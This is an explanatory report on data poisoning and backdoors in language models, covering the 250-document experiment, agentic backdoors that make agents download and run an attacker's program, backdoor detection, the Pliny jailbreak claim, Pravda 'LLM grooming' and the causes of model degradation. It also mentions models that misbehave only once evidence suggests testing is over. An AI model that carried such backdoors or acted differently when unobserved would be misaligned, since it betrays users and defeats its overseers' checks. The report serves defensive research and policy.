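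This overlap could help the institutes. The AI Security Institute plans to test for models that misbehave only when they have evidence that the date is later than the testing period. A backdoor triggered by a date would produce the same pattern. The institute also studies how to find the situations that make a model behave maliciously, including by examining the model's internal workings. This research is aimed at models that develop bad behaviour by themselves, but some of its methods might also find behaviour that an attacker planted.

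The argument does not show that past misuse findings were wrong, because that depends on how many models contain backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that researchers on a US programme ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. The researchers warned that this was no guarantee of safety. A detector can miss a backdoor it was not designed to find. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody has established how feasible tampering is in practice, and that some researchers expect security measures to be enough. Experiments on data poisoning give more direct evidence of what attackers could achieve.

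### Can separate teams still divide the work?

The best reply to the argument is that one team can rely on another's work without doing that work itself. A laboratory that tests a drug's side effects assumes that its sample matches the pills patients will take. The laboratory does not have to run the factory, but someone has to check that the factory's pills match the sample.

The two jobs also require different skills. Banerjee and Aarne recommend four kinds of protection for a model's integrity:

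- **Infrastructure security** controls who can enter the developer's systems, keeps logs that nobody can secretly alter, and guards against disloyal employees.
- **Data auditing** filters out suspicious material and records where the training data came from.
- **Model auditing** looks for signs of tampering in the model's answers and parameters.
- **AI control** accepts that some tampering may go unnoticed, and monitors the model in use to block harmful actions.

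Only model auditing closely resembles the evaluations that institutes already perform. A chemical weapons specialist can judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, but would be a poor choice to inspect a company's access logs. It therefore makes sense to have separate teams, possibly in separate agencies.

The integrity and misuse teams would need a reliable way to connect their results. One tool is a *checksum*, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The integrity team could record the checksum of the model it examined, and the misuse team could confirm that its own copy has the same one. Someone could also check the released version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums as a defense against attackers who replace a finished model with a poisoned copy.

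A checksum cannot show that the original model was clean. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer would calculate a valid checksum for a poisoned model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, argues more generally that signatures and records of origin improve transparency but do not establish that a model behaves safely. Similarly, safer file formats can stop an attacker from hiding a program in a model's file, but not from training the model to misbehave.

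Some discoveries would also concern both teams. If the integrity team found a trigger that disabled a model's safeguards, the misuse team would have to withdraw its reassuring result and test the model again with the trigger. If the misuse team noticed that an odd phrase made a model unusually helpful to criminals, it should ask the integrity team to find out why. Mandates that kept the teams from sharing sensitive findings would make this cooperation much harder.

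The misuse team can publish useful results before anyone has checked a model's integrity, if it states that it assumed the model had not been tampered with. It could identify the exact version it tested and add that nobody had examined the training data. A hospital choosing a chatbot would then know that the safeguards had worked in ordinary tests, and that it still needed to ask the developer where the data came from.

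## How real is the threat of data poisoning?

Data poisoning works in experiments, and an attacker may need much less planted text than researchers used to assume. About 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple, harmless backdoor, though harmful backdoors seem to need far more. The experiments also used models much smaller than today's largest. Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker, and the best-known claim about a commercial model rests on a single prompt.

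### The older view: a share of the data

Language models learn from text split into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a certain percentage of those tokens. For example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*.

If attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens of training text for each parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters would learn from 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that would have to plant 260 million tokens, or tens of thousands of long documents. Few attackers could get that much text into a dataset unnoticed.

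This view was also open to doubt because larger models can learn a pattern from fewer examples. If this roughly offsets the diluting effect of more clean text, the same number of documents could poison a small model and a large one.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers from the UK institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that possibility in October 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

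The researchers chose a harmless backdoor, which was supposed to make a poisoned model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. Anthropic explained that this behaviour is easy to measure and shows up during the first round of training. A backdoor that made a model write insecure code could be measured reliably only after further training. An attacker could still use gibberish to degrade a model on certain subjects. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied a general loss of quality instead, and used larger shares of poisoned data.

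To measure the attack's success, the team had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger. They then compared the *perplexity* of the continuations, which measures how unlikely their tokens are. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent prose, and an increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the writing had visibly broken down.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. The smallest model was the least affected, at about 240, while the larger ones mostly reached 400 to 500. The attack failed with 100 documents. Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference, which is the most direct evidence that the number of documents mattered more than their share of the training data.

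The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with the training data of the smallest and largest models, and with the older assumption of 0.1%.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned text in 250 documents | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens |
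| Share of the training data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents of this length needed to reach 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on almost 22 times as much text as the smallest, so poisoned text made up a share almost 22 times smaller. The backdoor still worked at that share, about one token in 620,000.

The team found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they further trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they trained finished models further on a smaller dataset, which is known as *fine-tuning*, and planted a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones they needed. The behaviour planted through fine-tuning is more dangerous, but an attacker would need access to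 a dataset that is usually better guarded than the public web.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents would be enough for models above 13 billion parameters, whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training would survive realistic safety training, or whether an attacker could get documents into a real company's dataset. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the experiment makes poisoning more plausible, but not that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

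### Can poisoning plant a dangerous behaviour?

In small models, a backdoor planted by data poisoning can survive later training on clean data, according to an experiment from October 2026. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the first round of training, then used only clean data in the later rounds to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the backdoor's trigger appeared, a poisoned agent would try to download and run an attacker's program on its user's machine.

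The poison made up 0.1% of the training data. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Trigger occurs naturally in the user's request | Attacker inserts the trigger in other material |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts makes it look stronger than testing a single attempt would. The measure still makes sense for a widely used agent, because the agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker would need only one success.

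Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a standard set of harmless command-line tasks, no poisoned agent issued the malicious command.

But the attack needed a lot of text. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, with the weaker kind of trigger. The agent then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose in the same series. Those 2,500 documents were short, with about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish. This suggests that making a model take a harmful action requires much more poisoned text than making it produce gibberish, though the two experiments differ in several ways and the 1.4% figure comes from one training run.

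The results also do not establish whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would still work as the training data grew. The attacks were more successful on larger models, but all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones learned more from the same poison. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but say they could not afford to test this.

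### Does later training remove the poison?

Hu and colleagues found that later training stages had little effect on their strongest backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first of three later stages and on 92.7% after the last.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After the model was trained on clean instruction-following data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, so the larger models recovered better in this study.

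*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports that a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after the researchers trained the model further on clean examples of preferred answers. Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor weaken slowly as they continued training on clean text.

Differences in the behaviours tested may explain part of the disagreement. A preference for Boeing can influence any conversation about aircraft, so later training has many chances to correct it, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger may never come up. In the fine-tuning case, the backdoor made the model obey harmful requests, and the clean examples directly taught it to be harmless. No one has tested this explanation properly, and a developer would be unwise to rely on safety training to clean a poisoned model.

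### Getting the text into a real dataset

An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. Anthropic regards this as the main obstacle, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments that strangers post under web pages. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and worked through three steps:

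1. About 3.4% of the pages had comments.
2. When the researchers replaced those comments with planted text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
3. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for form, language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the dataset whose filters the team used. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try to poison roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated comments.

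Their estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a small fraction as much poisoned text. The team also simulated the attack to avoid harming real websites. In a real attack, moderators and spam filters might have removed many of the comments, and companies may filter their data differently.

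Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Rewriting would therefore help much more against the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues studied than against a disinformation campaign. Attackers cannot plant poison through advertisements, because the text of advertisements does not reach the archive.

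Poisoning a dataset by buying expired web addresses may be easier when the dataset is a fixed list of links. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of one large image dataset this way for about $60. That estimate is older and specific to that dataset, whose list of addresses was public.

### Finding and removing backdoors

Researchers can detect some backdoors, usually when they have the model's parameters and the backdoor is simple. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs:

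- **Fixation on the trigger.** The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become less varied.
- **Leaked training text.** With the right prompting, a poisoned model may repeat parts of the data that poisoned it, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Imprecise triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a garbled version, is often enough to activate the backdoor, so testers need not guess it exactly.

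The last two signs narrow the search. The four-word trigger in the previous section's example had ten quadrillion possible combinations, but testers would have to try only 10,000 words if one word of the trigger were enough by itself.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It has more difficulty with a backdoor that makes a model write varied insecure code, which is closer to what a serious attacker might want. An outside tester also cannot use it on a model that the developer keeps private.

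*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder and larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The testers had the models' parameters and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but they had neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. Three automated search methods never found the trigger and mostly found ordinary jailbreaks instead.

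A simpler method did find the triggers. The researchers tried about 24,000 candidates one by one and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. However, they had put the real trigger on the list. This shows that a tester can recognise a trigger after trying it, but a real tester might never have it on their list. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method reliably exposes every backdoor. They also found that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could be a warning sign.

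Testers may also get close to a trigger without finding it. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases about deployment for a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but a person reading them might have guessed the trigger.

Methods for removing backdoors are less advanced than methods for detecting them. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* says the main remedy for a model that fails Microsoft's scan is to discard it. Discarding a model is easy for a company choosing among free ones, but very expensive for the developer who trained it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports some progress towards repair. Researchers identified internal features that respond to a trigger in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and suppressed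 the planted behaviour by switching some of them off. However, they already knew the triggers, and the behaviour was a harmless change of language.

Hu and colleagues recommend guarding against undetected backdoors by checking an agent's commands before they run, restricting its access to the computer, and asking a person to approve risky steps. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of defense AI control. It works less well against a chatbot that gives bad advice, because there is no command to block.

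### Reported cases outside the laboratory

The most widely cited case is the claim that planted text let users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model. The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post of 6 February 2025 by a security researcher and the jailbreaker who had published the planted text. Figueroa had already called it a real case of data poisoning on X on 29 January.

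As evidence, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator cited a prompt that told R1 to look into what Pliny had written about freeing AI models from their restrictions, and then to free itself. R1 complied without searching the internet, so they inferred that DeepSeek had trained it on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks. They also pointed to a July 2024 prediction that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

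The inference is plausible, since developers collect a lot of public code and text, but neither of them examined DeepSeek's training data. R1's training data might instead have included articles or forum posts about Pliny, which would have let it play the part the prompt described. Its safeguards might also have been weak enough to fail against many requests of this kind. The same prompt with an invented name would have been a useful comparison, but the post does not include one.

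Pliny made a similar claim about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In that case, he said the model's search tool had found text he had put online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Stack in *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* that he would call this indirect prompt injection. It would be data poisoning if a model had learned from the text during training. The outcome looks the same to a user, but a developer can block a web page immediately, while removing poison from a model's parameters may require new training.

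A second finding about R1 looks more like a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote more vulnerable code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. A backdoor would produce the same pattern of normal work most of the time and worse work after certain words. But trigger-like behaviour does not prove that anyone planted it, and CrowdStrike thought the flaw was probably an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, according to TechNadu's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers*.

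The clearest and crudest example of data poisoning is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users got to produce racist abuse and Holocaust denial in 2016. Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 described this to The Stack as poisoning. Everyone could see the damage, so the case provides little evidence about whether an attacker could hide a backdoor in a modern model.

There is no well-documented case of a hidden backdoor, but this is only modestly reassuring. The US scan that found no coordinated attacks covered only public models, and outsiders cannot scan private ones.

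### The Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites seem to have few readers. The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

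That mismatch raised the suspicion that the articles were meant for machines. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to target chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group called the tactic "LLM grooming".

#### NewsGuard's findings

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested the idea the following month by asking ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers.

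Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that Pravda was infiltrating "the retrieved data" of chatbots, which means the pages they look up while answering. Planting false pages for a chatbot to find is close to what the Japanese institute calls knowledge poisoning. Many accounts nevertheless treated NewsGuard's findings as proof that Russia had poisoned the chatbots' training data.

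#### The evidence against grooming

Researchers reran the exercise on 22 April 2025 and found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, describes how they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, but only four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

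The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. A smaller test, which its author called anecdotal, had a similar result. A commentator writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts, and ChatGPT and Copilot identified both stories as false.

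The Harvard journal's paper attributes the Pravda citations to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all of the citations came after very specific questions that closely matched Pravda's stories. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the site that invented it.

This is good evidence that most users will rarely see Pravda's claims, but weaker evidence that nobody is manipulating chatbots. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda citations appear across many kinds of questions. But a propagandist would have the best chance on subjects that no one else covers, and can create such a subject by making up a story. Lawfare therefore distinguishes falsehoods that enter chatbots' answers by accident from deliberate attempts to put them there, though both can take advantage of the same lack of coverage.

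Neither test separated what the chatbots had learned in training from what they found by searching. Testers could check this by asking the same questions with search switched off. If a chatbot still repeated a story that only Pravda had published, the story had probably been in its training data.

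## When is a degraded model a security problem?

A degraded model has become less accurate, less reliable or less available. Degradation is a security problem if an attacker caused it. But a model can also get worse because the world has changed since its training, because its developer trained it on the output of other models, or because its operator made a mistake or tried to save money. Users may see the same wrong answers whatever the cause.

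### Sabotage by an attacker

General sabotage makes a model worse at everything. In an early example from NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025), researchers wrote spam containing long strings of words from ordinary emails. A spam filter trained on these messages blocked more genuine mail. Developers can usually spot such an attack by monitoring accuracy, because the drop is large.

Narrow sabotage is harder to spot because it makes a model worse at only one task or for one group of people. NIST calls an attack on one group *subpopulation poisoning*. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is proportional to the size of the group, so attacking a small group requires few.

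In an invented example, a hospital's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month and gets 90% of them right. An attacker then makes it fail on every question about one heart drug, and these make up 2% of all questions.

| | Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the heart drug | 2,000 | 1,800 (90%) | 0 (0%) |
| About anything else | 98,000 | 88,200 (90%) | 88,200 (90%) |
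| All questions | 100,000 | 90,000 (90%) | 88,200 (88.2%) |

The overall score falls by only 1.8 percentage points, but patients who ask about the drug never get a correct answer. If the hospital checks the chatbot with 500 random questions, chance alone can easily move the score by two points, so the staff might ignore the drop. About ten of the 500 questions would concern the drug, and someone who read those answers would see that they were all wrong. A fixed test with no questions about the drug would show no drop.

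*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for medical models. Replacing one token in 100,000 of a popular training dataset with medical misinformation made models more likely to spread medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on harmful advice. One recommended vaccines for 20% of patients, compared with 99.5% after fine-tuning on clean examples. Another suggested dangerous drug combinations in 60% of cases, compared with 0.5%.

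The poisoned model that suggested dangerous combinations scored 61.2% on one of three benchmarks, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart. Yang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the poisoning hardly affected the models' general medical ability. A tester with both versions might have become suspicious, but a hospital that had bought only the poisoned one would have had nothing to compare it with. The attack needed many poisoned examples, so an attacker would need a good deal of control over the fine-tuning data.

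Doctors and pharmacists could notice this kind of sabotage because they know what the answers should be. Alber and colleagues used software to check models' answers against a structured database of medical facts and caught about 92% of the harmful content.

### A changing world

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, while laws, prices and medical advice change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, cites a test of eight leading models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. The models did much worse when a question required the current answer and often gave the old one, because older literature dominated their training data.

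This kind of degradation can also be narrow. If doctors stopped recommending a heart drug last year, a model that nobody has attacked might give bad advice about that drug and good advice about everything else, as in the invented example.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect of time more directly. They trained small models, each on web text from a single year, and tested them on text from other years. The models did worse as the gap between the years grew, especially when the test text was newer than the training text.

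The pattern is less regular in large commercial models. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on material from different years. Both did worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers, but better on questions about newer news stories. Results also depend on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that eight frontier models showed no decline on scientific papers from after their training when another model had written the questions, but did show one when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions.

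An institute that wants to know whether someone has damaged a model needs a recent baseline. Across 19 models and 12 datasets, Thomas and colleagues found that predicting a year's score from the previous year's score gave about a third less error than predicting it from the average of all earlier years.

Anyone with an up-to-date reference work can notice that a model is out of date. They can also check whether the model's wrong answer used to be right. If it was never right, outdated information probably doesn't explain the error.

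Developers can retrain a model to keep it current, but attackers can exploit the retraining. NIST describes software that detects cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain it because a plant's normal sensor readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the software later treats a real attack as normal.

### Training on the output of other models

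Developers sometimes train models on text written by other models, either deliberately, because good human writing is scarce, or by accident, because AI-written text is now common on the web. Using an automatic detector, Thomas and colleagues estimated that the share of AI-written text in two large web datasets rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The possible harm became widely known in July 2024, when *Nature* published a study of "model collapse", *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Later generations made more errors. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about something that "had been translated into more than 100"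 languages.

When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare facts tend to disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts that a model writes. A sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of not containing that fact. If the next model learns only from that sample, it cannot learn the fact or pass it on. Over many generations, the output becomes less varied as common material replaces rare material.

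#### What happens when developers keep real data?

Even in the original study, the models got only slightly worse when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) found that language models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

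Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with a simplified mathematical model. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the tenth has ten times as much as the first. If new data are added to the old, generation *i* adds at most 1/*i*² of that amount. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times that amount, however many generations follow.

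Keeping the old data did not prevent every loss. In an experiment with pictures of faces, quality still declined slowly, and the models seemed to stop producing less common details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows theoretically that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even when real data become a tiny share of the total. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen very quickly, though the examples of this are artificial.

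Some model-written text can even speed up training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Large training runs reached the same performance five to ten times faster when a third of the training text was web pages rewritten by a model and the rest was ordinary web text. Textbook-style passages written from scratch by a model did worse in large amounts, as the theory of collapse predicts. The experiments covered only one generation, so they don't show what happens after several.

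Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to complete failure. They argue that the worst predictions unrealistically assume developers throw away their old data. But they take the loss of rare cases seriously, and point out that an average score can hide it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still warn that even a small proportion of model-written text can cause collapse. That is too strong as a general rule, given the experiments on mixing.

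The developer is in the best position to notice the problem, because it knows what went into the training data and can check whether the model's writing is becoming less varied. Users with unusual needs may notice too, such as a patient with a rare disease who gets advice meant for people with a common one.

Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from data poisoning mainly by whether an attacker was involved. The two can overlap, because a model can pass on hidden traits through its output. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second model, built on the same original model, picked up the preference from that data. An attacker might be able to spread harmful behaviour the same way, and filtering the data for suspicious content might not stop it.

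### Faults and trade-offs by the operator

The company that runs a model can make it worse without retraining it. The best public evidence is Anthropic's account of two such episodes with its Claude models.

The first began in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three faults overlapped:

- **Misdirected requests:** the company's system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour.
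- **Corrupted output:** a wrong setting sometimes made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- **A software bug:** the program that chose the next word sometimes dropped the most likely one.

About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. An attacker who sabotaged a model for one group of customers could produce the same pattern.

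Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late that month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from single mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The second episode, in March and April 2026, included a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default because long delays had made the program appear frozen, though internal tests had shown a slight loss of ability. A separate bug made the model lose its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short made it worse at programming. That instruction had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop.

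Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, and after the first episode it denied lowering quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't fully check this, but customers can compare the dates and affected products in the accounts with their own experience. The March 2026 change also shows that degradation can be deliberate without being hostile, since Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in exchange for speed.

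An institute that had tested these models before release would not have found the faults, because they came from later changes to servers, software and settings. An attacker who broke into an operator's systems could make similar changes without changing the model's parameters.

### How can an investigator establish intent?

Suppose a chatbot stops warning patients that two medicines are dangerous to take together. An investigator would need different evidence for each possible cause, and the company would hold much of it.

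| Possible cause | Evidence to look for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Planted text, altered parameters or signs of a break-in | Mainly the developer or operator |
| Changing world | The chatbot's advice was correct when its training data was collected | Anyone with old and new medical guidelines |
| Training on model output | Other rare warnings are missing too, and model-written text has replaced real data | Mainly the developer |
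| Operator fault | The same model gives the warning on another server or with earlier settings | Mainly the operator |

Even this evidence may not show whether someone attacked the model. NIST cites research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data. For example, a model might link a clinic's name with a diagnosis because the clinic treats many patients who have it, or because someone planted false records.

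Engineers dealing with an ordinary outage have a similar problem, but they can begin repairs before they know whether anyone attacked them. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025) writes in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that its staff first suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the company's status page, which ran on separate systems, also went down by coincidence.

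The actual cause was a change to database permissions that doubled the size of a file used by a bot-detection machine-learning model. Some customers' sites went down. Others stayed up, but the model scored all their visitors as bots, so sites that blocked bots could have turned away real people. Engineers reduced the damage by bypassing part of the system about half an hour before they were confident of the cause, and later restored an earlier version of the file.

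Cybersecurity authorities can also get involved before anyone knows the cause. Under the EU's NIS 2 Directive of 2022, operators of essential services must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and say whether they suspect a malicious act. They can give the likely root cause in a final report about a month later.

A mandate limited to deliberate attacks is even harder to apply because finding the cause of a problem can take a long time. Cloudflare's engineers, with full access to their own systems, took a little over two hours to find the cause of their outage. Anthropic's staff took weeks to explain why Claude had got worse. An institute that needed a company's permission to see its data and logs would probably take longer.

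## Which other public bodies already protect models from attack?

Security agencies in Britain and the US already work to protect AI models from attack, mostly by publishing advice. The British government has a code of practice that covers data poisoning, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) has written detailed guidance on training data with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies. Both are voluntary for companies. But in December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to make its AI suppliers follow security rules that cover poisoning. No British or American body appears to routinely inspect the training data of frontier models.

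### A minister's answer on data poisoning

On 21 May 2026 a member of the UK Parliament asked whether the government had assessed the risks to British-developed AI from data poisoning, model manipulation and compromised software suppliers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 10 June (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He pointed to the UK institute for the most advanced systems and, for organisations in general, to the code of practice and a European standard based on it.

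Narayan said the institute had run "a large study on backdoor data poisoning", presumably the 250-document experiment. It had also attacked AI agents in what he called the largest study of its kind. That study found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. He said the institute works with AI developers and the National Cyber Security Centre to strengthen protections.

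He was asked whether his department had assessed the risks to British systems, and he did not say. But his answer helps to clarify who is responsible. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in 2025, his description of its work did not include protecting AI from attackers. Sixteen months later, a minister in the same department cited the institute first when asked about poisoning.

### What the British code asks for

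The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from its design to its disposal. In a 2024 government consultation, 80% of respondents supported the idea. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then turned the code into a standard with nearly identical wording, EN 304 223, and published it in December 2025 as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

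Both texts use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table gives the provisions most relevant to poisoning and tampering. An "operator" is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, such as a hospital that runs a chatbot.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Developers record where it came from, how they got it and how they used it | The record includes each page's web address and the date and time of collection |
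| Testing | Developers put every model they release through a security assessment | Developers and operators use independent security testers |
| Monitoring | Operators log what the system and its users do | Operators study the logs for signs of poisoning or other unexpected behaviour |
| Recovery | Developers and operators prepare and test a recovery plan | Operators can restore a version known to be good |

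Developers must also check and clean their data, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to users' feedback. That would help against attackers who try to change a chatbot by rating its answers. Developers who supply parts of a model to others must publish checksums for those parts.

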